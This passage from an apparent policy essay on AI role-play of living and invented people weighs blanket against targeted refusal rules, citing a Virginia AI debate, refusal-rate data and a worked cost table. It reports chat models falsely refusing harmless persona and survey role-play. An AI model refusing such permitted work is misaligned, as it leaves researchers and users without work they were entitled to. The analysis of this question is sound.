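Debate practice is similar in private but more contentious in public. In October 2025 John Reid, the Republican candidate for lieutenant governor of Virginia, held a 40-minute YouTube "debate" with an AI version of his opponent, Ghazala Hashmi, who had declined to debate him. Software imitating her voice read out her positions. Governing's *A Fake Debate in Virginia Raises Real Questions About AI in Politics* (2025) reports that Reid was open about using AI and that his campaign compiled the AI's answers from Hashmi's website, interviews and occasionally far-right news sites.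 Her spokesperson called it a "failed use of deepfakes", while the state Democratic Party jokingly declared the AI Hashmi the winner.

Hashmi had a fair complaint, because her opponent, Reid, chose what "she" said and used her voice to say it. GZERO Media's *DonBot is ready to debate* describes an earlier attempt by Bentley Hensel, an independent candidate for Congress, to debate a bot standing in for Representative Don Beyer. A rule against realistic replicas would have stopped Reid from using Hashmi's voice but let him practise against a text version of her before a real debate, while a blanket rule would have stopped both.

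Refusing every request would hinder research even when the people imitated have agreed. They had agreed in the studies by Wellyanto and colleagues and by Peng and colleagues, and a model that refused to imitate any living person could not have been used for either.

Models can also refuse to role-play people who don't exist. Chat models often decline politically charged survey questions when researchers ask them to answer as invented respondents, according to *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025). In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), researchers asked models how a given persona would label the relationship between two statements, and found that false refusals varied with the model and with how strictly the prompt demanded an answer. Training a model to refuse to role-play any real person might well make such refusals more common.

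### Does refusal prevent harm or move it?

A refusal prevents harm only if the user gives up, and users have plenty of alternatives. SpeechMap, an open research project, asks models to write contentious speech and measures the share of requests they complete. Mistral 3 Large, whose weights anyone can download, scored 98.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 34.9% with GPT-4o as the judge, and 29.0% after SpeechMap switched to a different judge model. That change is far too small to explain the gap between the two models. Mistral also publishes smaller models that run on a user's own computer, where no developer can monitor them.

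Image models are similarly easy to replace. In the test by Lee and colleagues, all but one of the open text-to-image models produced unsafe images more than 55% of the time. The first person convicted under the Take It Down Act had used more than 120 AI platforms and models, so one developer's refusal would probably not have stopped him.

Refusing to make sexual images prevents some harm even though other tools will make them, because many people who misuse one tool aren't determined enough to look for another. Some of those who had Grok undress strangers on X would probably not have gone looking for a "nudify" site.

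Displacement is a stronger argument against refusal when the role-play is in text. A fan who is refused a harmless conversation with a singer may move to a companion site that never breaks character. The fan is then less protected than if the first model had agreed and watched for signs of trouble.

### A worked comparison

Suppose that a model receives 10,000 requests to role-play living people. All the numbers here are invented. Under a blanket rule, the model refuses every request. Under a targeted rule, it refuses only those in which it detects deception, sexual content or a realistic replica. Detection is imperfect, so under the targeted rule it answers 10% of harmful requests and refuses 5% of harmless ones. Refusing a harmless request loses 1 point, and answering a harmful one loses 10, 100 or 1,000 points.

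If 10% of 10,000 requests are harmful, the blanket rule refuses 9,000 harmless requests. The targeted rule refuses 450 harmless requests and answers 100 harmful ones. If each harmless request refused counts as 1 penalty point and each harmful request answered counts as 10, the blanket rule totals 9,000 points and the targeted rule totals 450 + (100 × 10) = 1,450. The table repeats the calculation for other assumptions.

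| Share of requests that are harmful | Blanket rule | Targeted rule, 10 points per harm | Targeted rule, 100 points per harm | Targeted rule, 1,000 points per harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,900 | 595 | 1,495 | 10,495 |
| 10% | 9,000 | 1,450 | 10,450 | 100,450 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 5,250 | 50,250 | 500,250 |

The blanket rule wins when harmful requests are common or each harm is very costly. The two rules cost the same when the cost of one harm, in points, equals

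(1 − h) × (1 − f) ÷ (h × m)

where h is the share of requests that are harmful, f is the share of harmless requests that the targeted rule refuses, and m is the share of harmful requests that it misses. With 10% harmful requests, the break-even cost is 85.5 points. If the targeted rule missed 30% of harmful requests instead of 10%, the break-even would fall to 28.5, so a developer with poor detection has a better case for a blanket rule.

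Displacement changes the result only if harmful and harmless users switch tools at different rates. Suppose that half of the refused harmful users get what they want elsewhere, but only a fifth of the refused harmless users do. The blanket rule's extra refusals then prevent half as much harm, while the loss to harmless users falls by only a fifth. This raises the break-even point from 85.5 to about 137 points per harm, so at 100 points the targeted rule becomes the better one. If harmless users switched at a higher rate than harmful users, displacement would favour the blanket rule.

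A developer can run this comparison separately for each medium, using frequencies estimated from its own records. For realistic video, the targeted rule refuses nearly everything the blanket rule does, so the choice between them matters little. For text, a missed harm is usually less serious, since the user could have typed the same words. If harmful text requests are also rare, the top row applies, and at 10 points per harm the blanket rule's total is more than 16 times the targeted rule's. The exception is a live chat in which the model claims to be a real person, which can do serious harm, as Bue's death suggests. A developer that chooses the targeted rule should therefore put most of its effort into detecting that claim.
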